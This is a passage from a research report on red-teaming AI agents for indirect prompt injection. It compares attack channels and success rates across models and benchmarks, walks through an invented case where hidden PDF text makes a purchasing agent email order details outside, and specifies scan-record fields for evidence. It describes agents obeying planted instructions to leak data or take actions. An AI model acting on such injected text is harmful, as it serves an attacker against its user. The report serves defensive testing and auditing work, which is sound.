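Neither judge is a reliable reference for the other. The language model reads the planted text as part of the trace and could be misled by it. The article doesn't report how often the judges agreed on individual runs, or how either judge's verdicts compared with a person's on a sample. Similar totals could hide many disagreements that cancel out. The lab suggests using rules to rerun large tests cheaply and a language model to review the unclear cases.

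The overall average also understates what a selective attacker could do. The reported total implies that the seven methods without published rates averaged below 3%, about half the rate of an undisguised instruction, so most of the elaborate methods made the attack worse. An attacker who tried a few methods and kept the best would succeed at a rate closer to the 16% or 17% for false completion than to the average of 5% or 6%.

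### Pasted text and real files

Many red-team tests paste the malicious words into a prompt or a simulated tool result, which skips the software that extracts text from files. The lab's comparison shows how misleading this shortcut can be. Its published percentages for full success, by the rules, correspond to these counts out of 455 runs each:

| Channel | Text mode | File mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Unicode | 0 (0.0%) | 116 (25.5%) |
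| Skills | 65 (14.3%) | 73 (16.0%) |
| Documents | 25 (5.5%) | 33 (7.3%) |
| Web pages | 23 (5.1%) | 20 (4.4%) |
| PDF metadata | 29 (6.4%) | 15 (3.3%) |
| Chat messages | 43 (9.5%) | 6 (1.3%) |

Hidden Unicode uses characters that a person cannot see, like those in the October invoice email. It never worked as pasted text but was the most successful of the channels with published rates when delivered as a real file. The lab attributes such differences to encoding and how software parses files, but does not identify the exact cause here. The extraction step may have turned the invisible characters into readable ones.

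The lack of a single successful attack in 455 runs suggests that the model received nothing it could read. The runs covered every attack method and every goal, including the three that required only a written reply, and a model that understood the text would probably have followed the injected instructions at least once. The session log could settle this because it stores the text that the source tool returned in each mode.

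A team that tested only pasted text would have recorded this channel as safe. A scanner tested the same way would not have received the input that misled the agent.

Real files are not always more dangerous than text. Poisoned chat messages worked seven times as often in text mode as in real files, and most of the other differences amount to a few runs. The file results also depend on the test's own source tools, which extracted the text. Liu and Ming's PDFs produced different text in different programs, so another file reader might give different rates.

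### Goals that need words and goals that need an action

According to the language-model judge, the agent fully complied in 35.7% of runs when the goal was to put a canary in the answer and in 2.5% when the goal required a sensitive action.

The three word-only goals account for 1,248 runs and about 446 full successes, while the 32 action goals account for 13,312 runs and only about 333 full successes. More than half of the full successes therefore come from three goals that could not have sent an email or moved any money. With equal numbers of runs for both kinds of goal, the same agent would have had an overall success rate of about 19% instead of 5.3%.

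The agent also called action tools more often than it achieved the attacker's goal. If each of the 641 recorded calls came from a different run, the language model classified only about half of those runs as full successes. In the others, the agent may have used the wrong address, left out a detail or done something unrelated. If the agent uses the wrong account number for a payment, the attacker gets nothing, but the user may still lose the money.

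A red-team chain that ends with a canary in the agent's answer shows that a document influenced what the agent wrote, but it is weak evidence that the same document could make the agent act.

### LivePI's tests with real accounts

The simulated tools accepted every call. On a real system, a call might fail because the agent lacks permission or the network blocks it. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw with real accounts. They installed it on a virtual machine and connected it to test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attackers' goals included forwarding private email, switching off the firewall and transferring money.

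An attack counted as successful only if the planted content affected the run and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. GPT-5.3 judged the traces, and the researchers also checked for concrete effects, such as an email in the outbox, a wallet transaction or a changed security setting. These effects are stronger evidence than a recorded attempt. However, testing with real accounts is slower, and the benchmark has 169 cases per model. One of the tested models is from the same family as the judge, which could bias the results.

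| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Email | 50 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Local files | 50 | 0 | 6 | 17 | 25 | 15 |
| Linked code repositories | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Overall success rate | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
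| Rate without group chat | 154 | 1.9% | 8.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 22.7% |

Every attack through a group chat worked on every model. Zhao and colleagues traced this to OpenClaw, which labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user, so the models followed them as if they were the user's orders. This labelling accounts for most of Claude's overall rate, which falls from 10.7% to 1.9% without the 15 group-chat cases.

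The researchers also tested a defence that combined a scan of incoming text with rules for tool calls. The scan used fixed patterns and only raised warnings. The rules then allowed each call, blocked it or held it for a person to review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack reached its goal before a call was blocked or held for review. During ordinary work, the defence interrupted nine of 899 tool calls. Seven of the rules covered the specific resources that the test attacked, and the researchers do not present the result as general protection. The result also cannot be credited to the scan alone, because the rules decided whether to stop a call.

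### Injection rates for current models

Developers publish their own injection results in system cards, the reports on safety tests that accompany new models. This report's most recent OpenAI figures come from the October 2026 card for GPT-6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, the kind that arrive in documents, for an indirect failure rate of 2.87%. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. Both developers released newer models in November.

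Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to compare with other models. The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on that model. This suggests that the model resists most existing tests, but the claim comes from the benchmark's maker and doesn't give an attack success rate.

| Test | Model | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
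| Tencent Zhuque Lab, August 2026 | deepseek-v4-flash | 13 fixed methods, simulated actions | 5.3% to 5.6% succeeded |
| Zhao and colleagues, May 2026 | Five models in OpenClaw | 169 fixed cases, real accounts | 10.7% to 29.6% succeeded |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injections | 2.87% succeeded |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 0.41% succeeded |

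It would be a mistake to read this table as a ranking. Claude Fable 5's rate is about a thirteenth of deepseek-v4-flash's, but the two models faced different attacks, with different goals and tools. Even the denominators may differ. Digital Applied notes that the Fable 5 test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios that an attacker broke within 200 attempts, the model is very hard to attack. If it is the share of single attempts that worked, and each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time:

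1 − (1 − 0.0041)^200 ≈ 0.56

The 56% figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. Still, readers can draw opposite conclusions from a rate reported without its unit. In an early 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that only one of three developers published how the success rate changed between one attempt and 200.

The choice of attacks matters as much. In *GPT-Red* (July 2026), OpenAI wrote that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so it trained a model to find new attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks from that model, but more often on those that arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A low failure rate on direct attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles poisoned documents. OpenAI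 also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons between two models from one developer are easier to trust when they use the same test for both.

The program around the model also changes the result, as OpenClaw's labels did in the group-chat attacks and the swapped setups did in Pulipaka and colleagues' memory tests. With DeepSeek Harness, a run also depends on which plug-ins and tools the developer has connected, as Hyrax points out. Tencent's result comes from one model in one configuration with the extra protections off, and switching on a guard could lower it without any change to the model.

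A fair comparison would need the same attacks, agent program and success criteria for every model. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government AI institutes have already worked together on a study of a large public attack competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic also reports results on ART, a benchmark drawn from an earlier competition with 1.8 million submissions. Most of ART is private, to limit misuse and keep developers from tuning their models to it. Zhao and colleagues note that the small public part does not work against frontier models, so outsiders cannot use ART to repeat the developers' tests.

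## What a scan record should show in a red-team chain

An outsider who cannot repeat a test can judge it only by its records. The records from the seven cases described so far differ greatly, and few include a scan of the document that carried the attack.

| Case | Where the document entered | When a scan ran or could have run | What the log contains | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
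| Emails to assistants | The mailbox | EchoLeak: before the model received the email. October invoice: at the mail gateway | EchoLeak: the leak, but no classifier score. Invoice: the email and the signals that fired | EchoLeak's whole chain worked in a demonstration. Someone sent the invoice email with a hidden instruction |
| Instruction file for Codex | A library wrote it during the task | No scan ran. One could have covered the library, or the new file before Codex read it | The planted file, the changed code and the pull request | Codex followed the planted file at least once |
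| PDF passed between two agents | The PDF reader, then shared memory | A keyword filter checked memory writes, but nothing scanned the PDF's text | A canary's position at each stage | With DeepSeek, the filter stopped an attack that otherwise worked every time |
| False memory | A document the user asked about | A language model scanned other documents in a separate test | Notes saved and retrieved, and later behaviour | Agents took the attacker's action in later sessions where a planted note was available |
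| CrackedPDFs | No agent was involved | Before text extraction | Each file's label and score | The detector separated most of this dataset's poisoned files from its harmless ones |
| Agent skills | Public registries | At submission and in later rescans | Scanner verdicts, and SkillSentry's runs with and without a skill | One skill caused files to disappear in a test |
| 14,560 recorded runs | Six source tools | No scan ran. One could have run before the next prompt | Each step from planted content to simulated action | In some runs, the agent attempted the attacker's action after reading the planted content |

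Only EchoLeak links a scan of the incoming document to what the assistant did with that document, but the published account does not include the scan's score.

### Six claims and the evidence for each

A scan record stores what the scanner inspected in one scan, how and when it did so, and the result. Testers often cite a scan record for claims that it cannot support alone. A full account of an attack includes six claims, and each needs its own evidence.

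1. The artifact held the payload, meaning the content the attacker planted. The evidence is the file itself, its hash and the payload's position in it.
2. The scanner flagged that payload. The alert has to point to the payload, and a matched harmless copy should not trigger the same alert.
3. The agent received the payload. The payload, or a canary inside it, has to appear in the text that the agent program sent to the model.
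4. The payload changed the agent's behaviour. Repeated runs with the poisoned file have to differ from repeated runs with the harmless copy.
5. An effect followed. The evidence comes from the system the agent acted on, such as a mail server's entry or a changed file. A simulated tool can show only an attempt.
6. Enforcing the scan would have prevented the effect. The team has to rerun the attack with blocking switched on and find that the effect no longer occurs.

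A scanner usually raises an alert about a file without any information about the agent. The agent may never open the file, or its file reader may drop the flagged passage. If the passage reaches the agent, the agent will often ignore it. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, collected attack texts from twenty public datasets, including the entries to two attack competitions. Only about 2% of the distinct competition entries achieved their objective. A scanner that correctly flagged every one of them would therefore have raised about 49 alerts on failed attacks for each alert on a successful one.

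An agent may obey an instruction in a poisoned file but have no effect because its tool call fails. An alert on the file doesn't prove that blocking it would have helped, since the same instruction might be in the body of the email that carried the file, or the agent might have taken the action anyway as part of its normal work.

There may be no evidence that an agent received a payload unless someone arranges to keep it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, note that the MCP specification does not require anyone to log tool calls. A red team therefore has to switch on its own logging before the test and should store the returned text as well as the tool's name.

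### The fields of a scan record

Most of these fields answer a question that one of the seven cases left open.

| Field | What to store | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | A hash of the exact bytes scanned | Shows whether the agent read the version that the scanner inspected |
| Origin | The sender or address, any parent file, and the tool that fetched it | Lets an investigator find other files from the same source |
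| Time | When the scan began and ended, and when the agent first read the file | A scan that finished after the read could not have protected that run |
| Scanner and settings | Version, date of the rules, model used and options | The same scanner can give different results after an update |
| Parts inspected and skipped | Pages, images, comments, metadata, attachments and linked files | The payload may be in a part that the scanner did not read |
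| Extraction method | The program, its version and settings, and a hash of the extracted text | The scanner and the agent can receive different text from one file |
| Location of the finding | The page and passage, or the position in the file | Shows whether the alert concerns the payload or something harmless nearby |
| Score and threshold | Both numbers, for each component of the scanner | Separates a narrow miss from a complete one |
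| Raw output | The scanner's full response, unedited | A short verdict can leave out conflicting evidence |
| Action taken | Blocked, removed a passage, warned or only logged | An alert that stopped nothing is not a defence |

A scan record should list each detector's score separately because scanners often combine several detectors. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes an incident in which phishing pages used altered brand logos. The pages evaded the model that looks for imitations of known brands, but other parts of the same commercial detector flagged them. A record with only the final verdict would have hidden the first model's failure, and the other parts might miss the next attack.

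If the scanner and the agent program run on different machines, their clocks need to agree, because an error of a few seconds can reverse the apparent order of a scan and a read. Recording the agent's step number next to the time in the scan record avoids most of this problem.

### What a clean result must disclose

In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported malicious AI models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The site's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged them. According to MITRE, the attackers seem to have corrupted the files deliberately, so that the malicious code ran before loading failed. Picklescan needed to read the whole file. Hugging Face removed the models and changed the scanner.

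A file a scanner could not finish reading should never receive the same result as a file it read in full. Marking both "clean" hides this difference. A more useful result would be: "No finding at or above 0.80 in the text of pages 1 to 3. The scan finished without errors. It did not inspect the metadata or the image on page 2."

For a clean result, the team should also record the kinds of attack the scanner looks for, since a scanner that looks only for instructions will pass a document full of false facts. A clean result is weak evidence if the scanner misses half of the attacks it looks for, so the team should include the scanner's recall on similar files, if known, and the number of files used to measure it.

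Tests of the agent need the same care. *Policy driven agentic red teaming*, presented by Azmat, Pandraju and colleagues at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes a pipeline that marks a testing program as unsupported for a scenario if the program cannot reach the part of the system under attack or observe whether the attack worked. Recording a failed attack instead would credit the agent with resistance that the test had not shown.

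### A supplier's PDF and a purchasing agent

In this invented chain, a company asks its purchasing agent to obtain a quotation and draft an order. The company's red team controls a test supplier account and has hidden a passage in white type in that supplier's PDF. The passage contains a canary and an instruction to send the order details to an outside address, which also belongs to the red team.

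| Time | Event | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | A scan of the supplier folder reports no findings in its 12 files | Scan record with 12 hashes |
| 09:00:04 | Step 1: the agent reads the purchase request | Tool call and result |
| 09:00:09 | Step 2: it checks the list of approved suppliers | Tool call and result |
| 09:00:15 | Step 3: it asks the supplier for a quotation | Tool call and result |
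| 09:00:31 | The supplier's PDF arrives | Portal entry and file hash |
| 09:00:35 | A second scan flags a passage on page 3 but only warns | Scan record |
| 09:00:41 | Step 4: the PDF reader returns the text to the agent | Returned text, with the canary |
| 09:00:52 | Step 5: the agent asks to email the order details to the outside address | Tool call with the address |
| 09:00:53 | The mail server accepts the message | Server entry and the received email |
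| 09:01:10 | Step 6: the agent saves the draft order and reports that it has finished | Draft order and final message |

The completed record of the second scan could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| File hash | SHA-256, beginning 7c1e (full value in the archive) |
| Origin | Test supplier's account, fetched through the supplier portal |
| Time | 09:00:33 to 09:00:35, six seconds before the agent's first read at step 4 |
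| Scanner and settings | Invented scanner, version 2.3, rules of 1 December 2026, default options |
| Parts inspected | Text of pages 1 to 3 |
| Parts skipped | Metadata and one image on page 2 |
| Extraction method | Same PDF reader, version and settings as the agent; the hashes of the two extracted texts match |
| Location of the finding | Page 3, white text, characters 4,120 to 4,310, which include the canary |
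| Score and threshold | 0.91, with a threshold of 0.80 |
| Raw output | Stored in the restricted archive |
| Action taken | Warning written to the log; the file went to the agent |

The team then makes a harmless copy of the PDF. Its white text has the same length and position but gives ordinary delivery terms, so the presence of hidden text alone cannot distinguish the poisoned file. The copy scores 0.34. When the agent is given the copy, it drafts the order and sends nothing to the outside address. When the team reruns the poisoned file with blocking on, the PDF never reaches the agent, which reports that the quotation is unavailable.

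One run of each kind could still be luck, so the team repeats each of them until it has 20.

| File and setting | Payload reached the agent | Email went to the outside address | Agent drafted the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, warning only | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Harmless copy, warning only | No payload | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Poisoned, blocking on | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
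| Harmless copy, blocking on | No payload | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

These records support all six claims for this file and this agent. The last row is easy to leave out, but it matters because a gateway that blocked every PDF would also have stopped every attack. The harmless copy shows that this gateway let at least one ordinary quotation through, even with hidden text in it.

### Three conclusions that go too far

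The 09:00 scan shows only that the scanner found nothing in the 12 files it covered. The quotation arrived 31 seconds later, so it was not scanned. Even if the scan was accurate, a manager cannot conclude from it that the agent worked with clean files.

The difference between 14 of 20 and 0 of 20 supports the claim that the PDF caused the email. The timeline alone shows only that the scanner flagged the PDF and the email followed. Purchasing agents send order details to outside addresses all the time, and this agent might have picked up the address from the supplier list. A single run with an alert followed by an email would justify only a suspicion, though the canary's place next to the address would make it a strong one.

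The scanner blocked the attack in all 20 runs, but this doesn't show that it stops this kind of attack, because every run used the same file. If a scanner gives a file the same score every time, repeated runs provide only one observation of its ability to detect attacks. A reworded passage might score 0.79 and not be blocked. Measuring recall requires many different poisoned files, and a useful false positive rate requires many ordinary ones, since real attacks are rare.

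### How many runs are enough

The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate which true rates are compatible with a small sample. If p is the observed share of successes in n runs, the interval runs between these two values:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. When no attack succeeds, p is zero and the upper limit simplifies to:

z² / (n + z²)

If an attack fails in all three runs, the 95% Wilson upper bound on its success rate is 3.84 / 6.84, or 56%. A model that appears immune after three runs could therefore still be vulnerable to an attack that works more than half the time.

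| Runs, all without a success | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 56% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 73 | 5% |
| 381 | 1% |

In the purchasing example, the range is 48% to 85% for 14 successes in 20 runs, and 0% to 16% for none in 20. The ranges are far enough apart to show that the poisoned file made a difference. The log is stronger evidence than the 20 runs that the email is impossible with blocking on, because it shows that the payload never reached the agent.

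The formula assumes that every run is independent and has the same chance of success. Wang's runs are nearly repeatable, so they are not independent. Running different attacks once each creates another difficulty, illustrated by a large benchmark from May 2026. *AgentKillChain* (O'Connor, 2026) tested 45 models in 40 scenarios with simulated tools and scored the results with fixed rules. Under these rules, 25 of the 1,800 evaluations (1.39%) produced an unsafe response, and 35 of the models had none.

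For any one of those 35 models, zero in 40 gives an upper limit of 9%. But the 40 scenarios are eight kinds of attack, each in five settings, and most of the attacks use the same planted words in every setting. If the settings add little, the effective sample size is closer to eight, and the limit rises to 32%. O'Connor ran each scenario once and notes that the results therefore cannot provide confidence intervals.

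One of the 35 was deepseek-v4-flash. When Tencent's lab later tested it, attacks fully succeeded between 5% and 6% of the time. The two results do not conflict, because the lab used different attacks and a model that fails 5.6% of the time would still withstand 40 independent attempts in a row about one time in ten.

The average also doesn't show that the failures were concentrated in one kind of attack. Attacks that presented a dangerous tool call as a routine check made up an eighth of the evaluations but produced 16 of the 25 unsafe responses. A team should report the number of unsafe responses for each kind of attack as well as the total. O'Connor also warns against treating the absence of failures in 225 evaluations of delayed memory attacks as evidence that long-term memory is safe.

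### Publishing a record without publishing the attack

A full record contains a working attack and possibly the company's data, so a team may not want to release it. O'Connor publishes the attack prompts but removes the text of each live run. The public files keep the names of the model and attack, the scoring flags, the number of characters, and a SHA-256 digest of the original request and response. A digest is a short value computed from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text changes.

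If a dispute arises, O'Connor can show the private traces to an auditor, who can recompute the digests and confirm that nobody has altered the traces since publication. But a reader with only the public files cannot tell whether the scoring rules were right. A flag for an unsafe tool call might come from a real request or from an ambiguous sentence, and the digest does not reveal which. Replaying an exact run also requires the private archive.

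A team can let readers check more by keeping two versions of the record:

| Item | Restricted version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Full text | Its kind, length and location, and a keyed digest |
| Agent's run | Complete trace | Order of steps, tool names, steps where the canary appeared, and a digest |
| Scanner output | Complete | Type of finding, and whether it matched the payload |
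| Score | Exact value | Above or below the threshold |
| Private data | Complete | Marked placeholders |

The digest of a short or predictable text needs to be computed with a secret key. Otherwise, anyone can compute the digests of likely texts, such as every possible account number of a given length, until one matches.

Exact scores can help an attacker too. MITRE describes researchers who found that Proofpoint's email protection left its model's scores in message headers. They sent many emails through the system to collect those scores. An attacker with the same access could adjust a message and see whether its score improved.

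### Finding the poisoned source

The red team in the purchasing example knew which file was poisoned. A company auditing a live agent may have thousands of emails, pages and records and not know which contain planted instructions. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for these instructions by questioning the agent.

PI-Hunter first lists the agent's tools and the outside sources they can reach. It then writes ordinary-looking requests aimed at each source, such as a request to check a mailbox, and encourages the agent to quote or list what it finds. A language model examines each run for signs of planted instructions. PI-Hunter rewrites the requests based on the results and tries again, for ten rounds by default. Once it finds a poisoned source, it temporarily blocks that source so that later rounds test others.

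He and colleagues measure precision and recall by source. The next table gives recall on AgentDojo with the strongest attack they tested. Recall here is the share of poisoned sources that PI-Hunter names. The baseline is another automated tester that questions the agent without PI-Hunter's method.

| Model in the audited agent | Defence | Baseline | PI-Hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 25.5% | 83.4% |
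| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 51.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None | 55.5% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 34.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 15.4% | 29.6% |

PI-Hunter did better than the baseline in every row, but it missed between 17% and 70% of the poisoned sources, so a source it does not name may still be poisoned. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, its precision was 79.6%, which means about one in five of the sources it named was harmless. A person or a scanner should therefore check each source it names.

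PI-Hunter's recall was lower with PIGuard, possibly because PIGuard removed planted text before it reached the agent. That would be a success for the defence, but PI-Hunter checks only what passes through the agent, so it would miss a source that is still poisoned. The planted text would still be there if the company later replaced PIGuard or added a route around it. Scanning the stored files directly would avoid this problem.

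A correct find shows that a source held planted text and that the agent could retrieve it. It does not show that the agent would obey the text during normal work, because PI-Hunter writes its requests to draw the text out. The most useful result to record is the ingestion path, which is He and colleagues' term for the combination of a source and the tool that brought its content in. Two tools can read the same mailbox, and a scan attached to one does not cover the other. He and colleagues have not yet tested PI-Hunter on live systems.

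### What existing standards require

The closest thing to a standard scan record is SARIF, a file format for the results of programs that check code without running it. A scanner for poisoned documents could use it too. OASIS, a technical standards organisation, approved version 2.1.0 in March 2020. The specification, *sarif 2.1.0*, requires few of the fields recommended above.

| Item | Status in SARIF 2.1.0 |
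|---|---|
| Name of the scanner | Required |
| List of results | Required for an actual scan, but may be empty |
| Message explaining each result | Required |
| Whether the scan finished successfully | Required only if the file includes details of how the scanner ran, which are optional |
| File hash, scanner version, times and location of a finding | Optional |
| Score | Optional, as a priority from 0 to 100 |
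| Agent's read time, text extraction method, and whether the scan blocked the file | No dedicated field, but custom properties can hold them |

A valid SARIF file can name a scanner, contain an empty list of results, and omit which document the scanner inspected. GitHub's *About SARIF output* notes that many features of the format are optional. SARIF also lets a scanner record each check separately as a pass, a failure, not applicable or in need of review, which is a better way to report a clean scan than an empty list. A scanner can also list the placeholders that replaced sensitive text, so that a reader does not mistake them for the original.

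ATLAS is more useful for recording the attack chain than the scan. Its case studies record whether an event was an exercise or a real incident, who carried it out, what the target was and when it happened. They then list the attack's steps in order, each with a technique, a description and a link to the next step. Labelling EchoLeak an exercise would have prevented the confusion over Reddy and Gujral's statement that someone had "weaponized" it. But the case studies are summaries for other defenders. For example, the entry for a 2024 exercise in which the security company Zenity planted false bank details in Microsoft 365 Copilot has no file hash or scan result, and it includes the full payload.

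OWASP (2025), a nonprofit organisation for software security, announced a red-teaming guide for generative AI in January 2025 and has since issued a manual that divides the work into eight phases. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* comes closest to a rule about evidence. It advises teams to decide before a test which layers of the system they will cover, how deeply and with how many attacks, and then to list the kinds of threat they did not test, since "coverage gaps are findings". The same principle supports having a scan record list the parts of a file that the scanner skipped.

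The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, but neither specifies which fields a document scan should record. Damianakis and Psounis found that NIST, MITRE and OWASP classify prompt injection differently and have little in common beyond the distinction between direct and indirect attacks. None of the more than twenty public datasets they surveyed uses a standard set of categories. A scan record that gives only a category, such as "context manipulation", should therefore include the name of the list it comes from.

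Neither SARIF nor the ATLAS case studies require a harmless copy, a rerun with blocking, or a comparison of the scan time with the agent's first read, so a team that wants these has to make them mandatory in its own template. The team can still store the scan as SARIF, with the file hash, skipped parts, read time and action taken as mandatory entries, and keep the agent's log beside it under the same run number.
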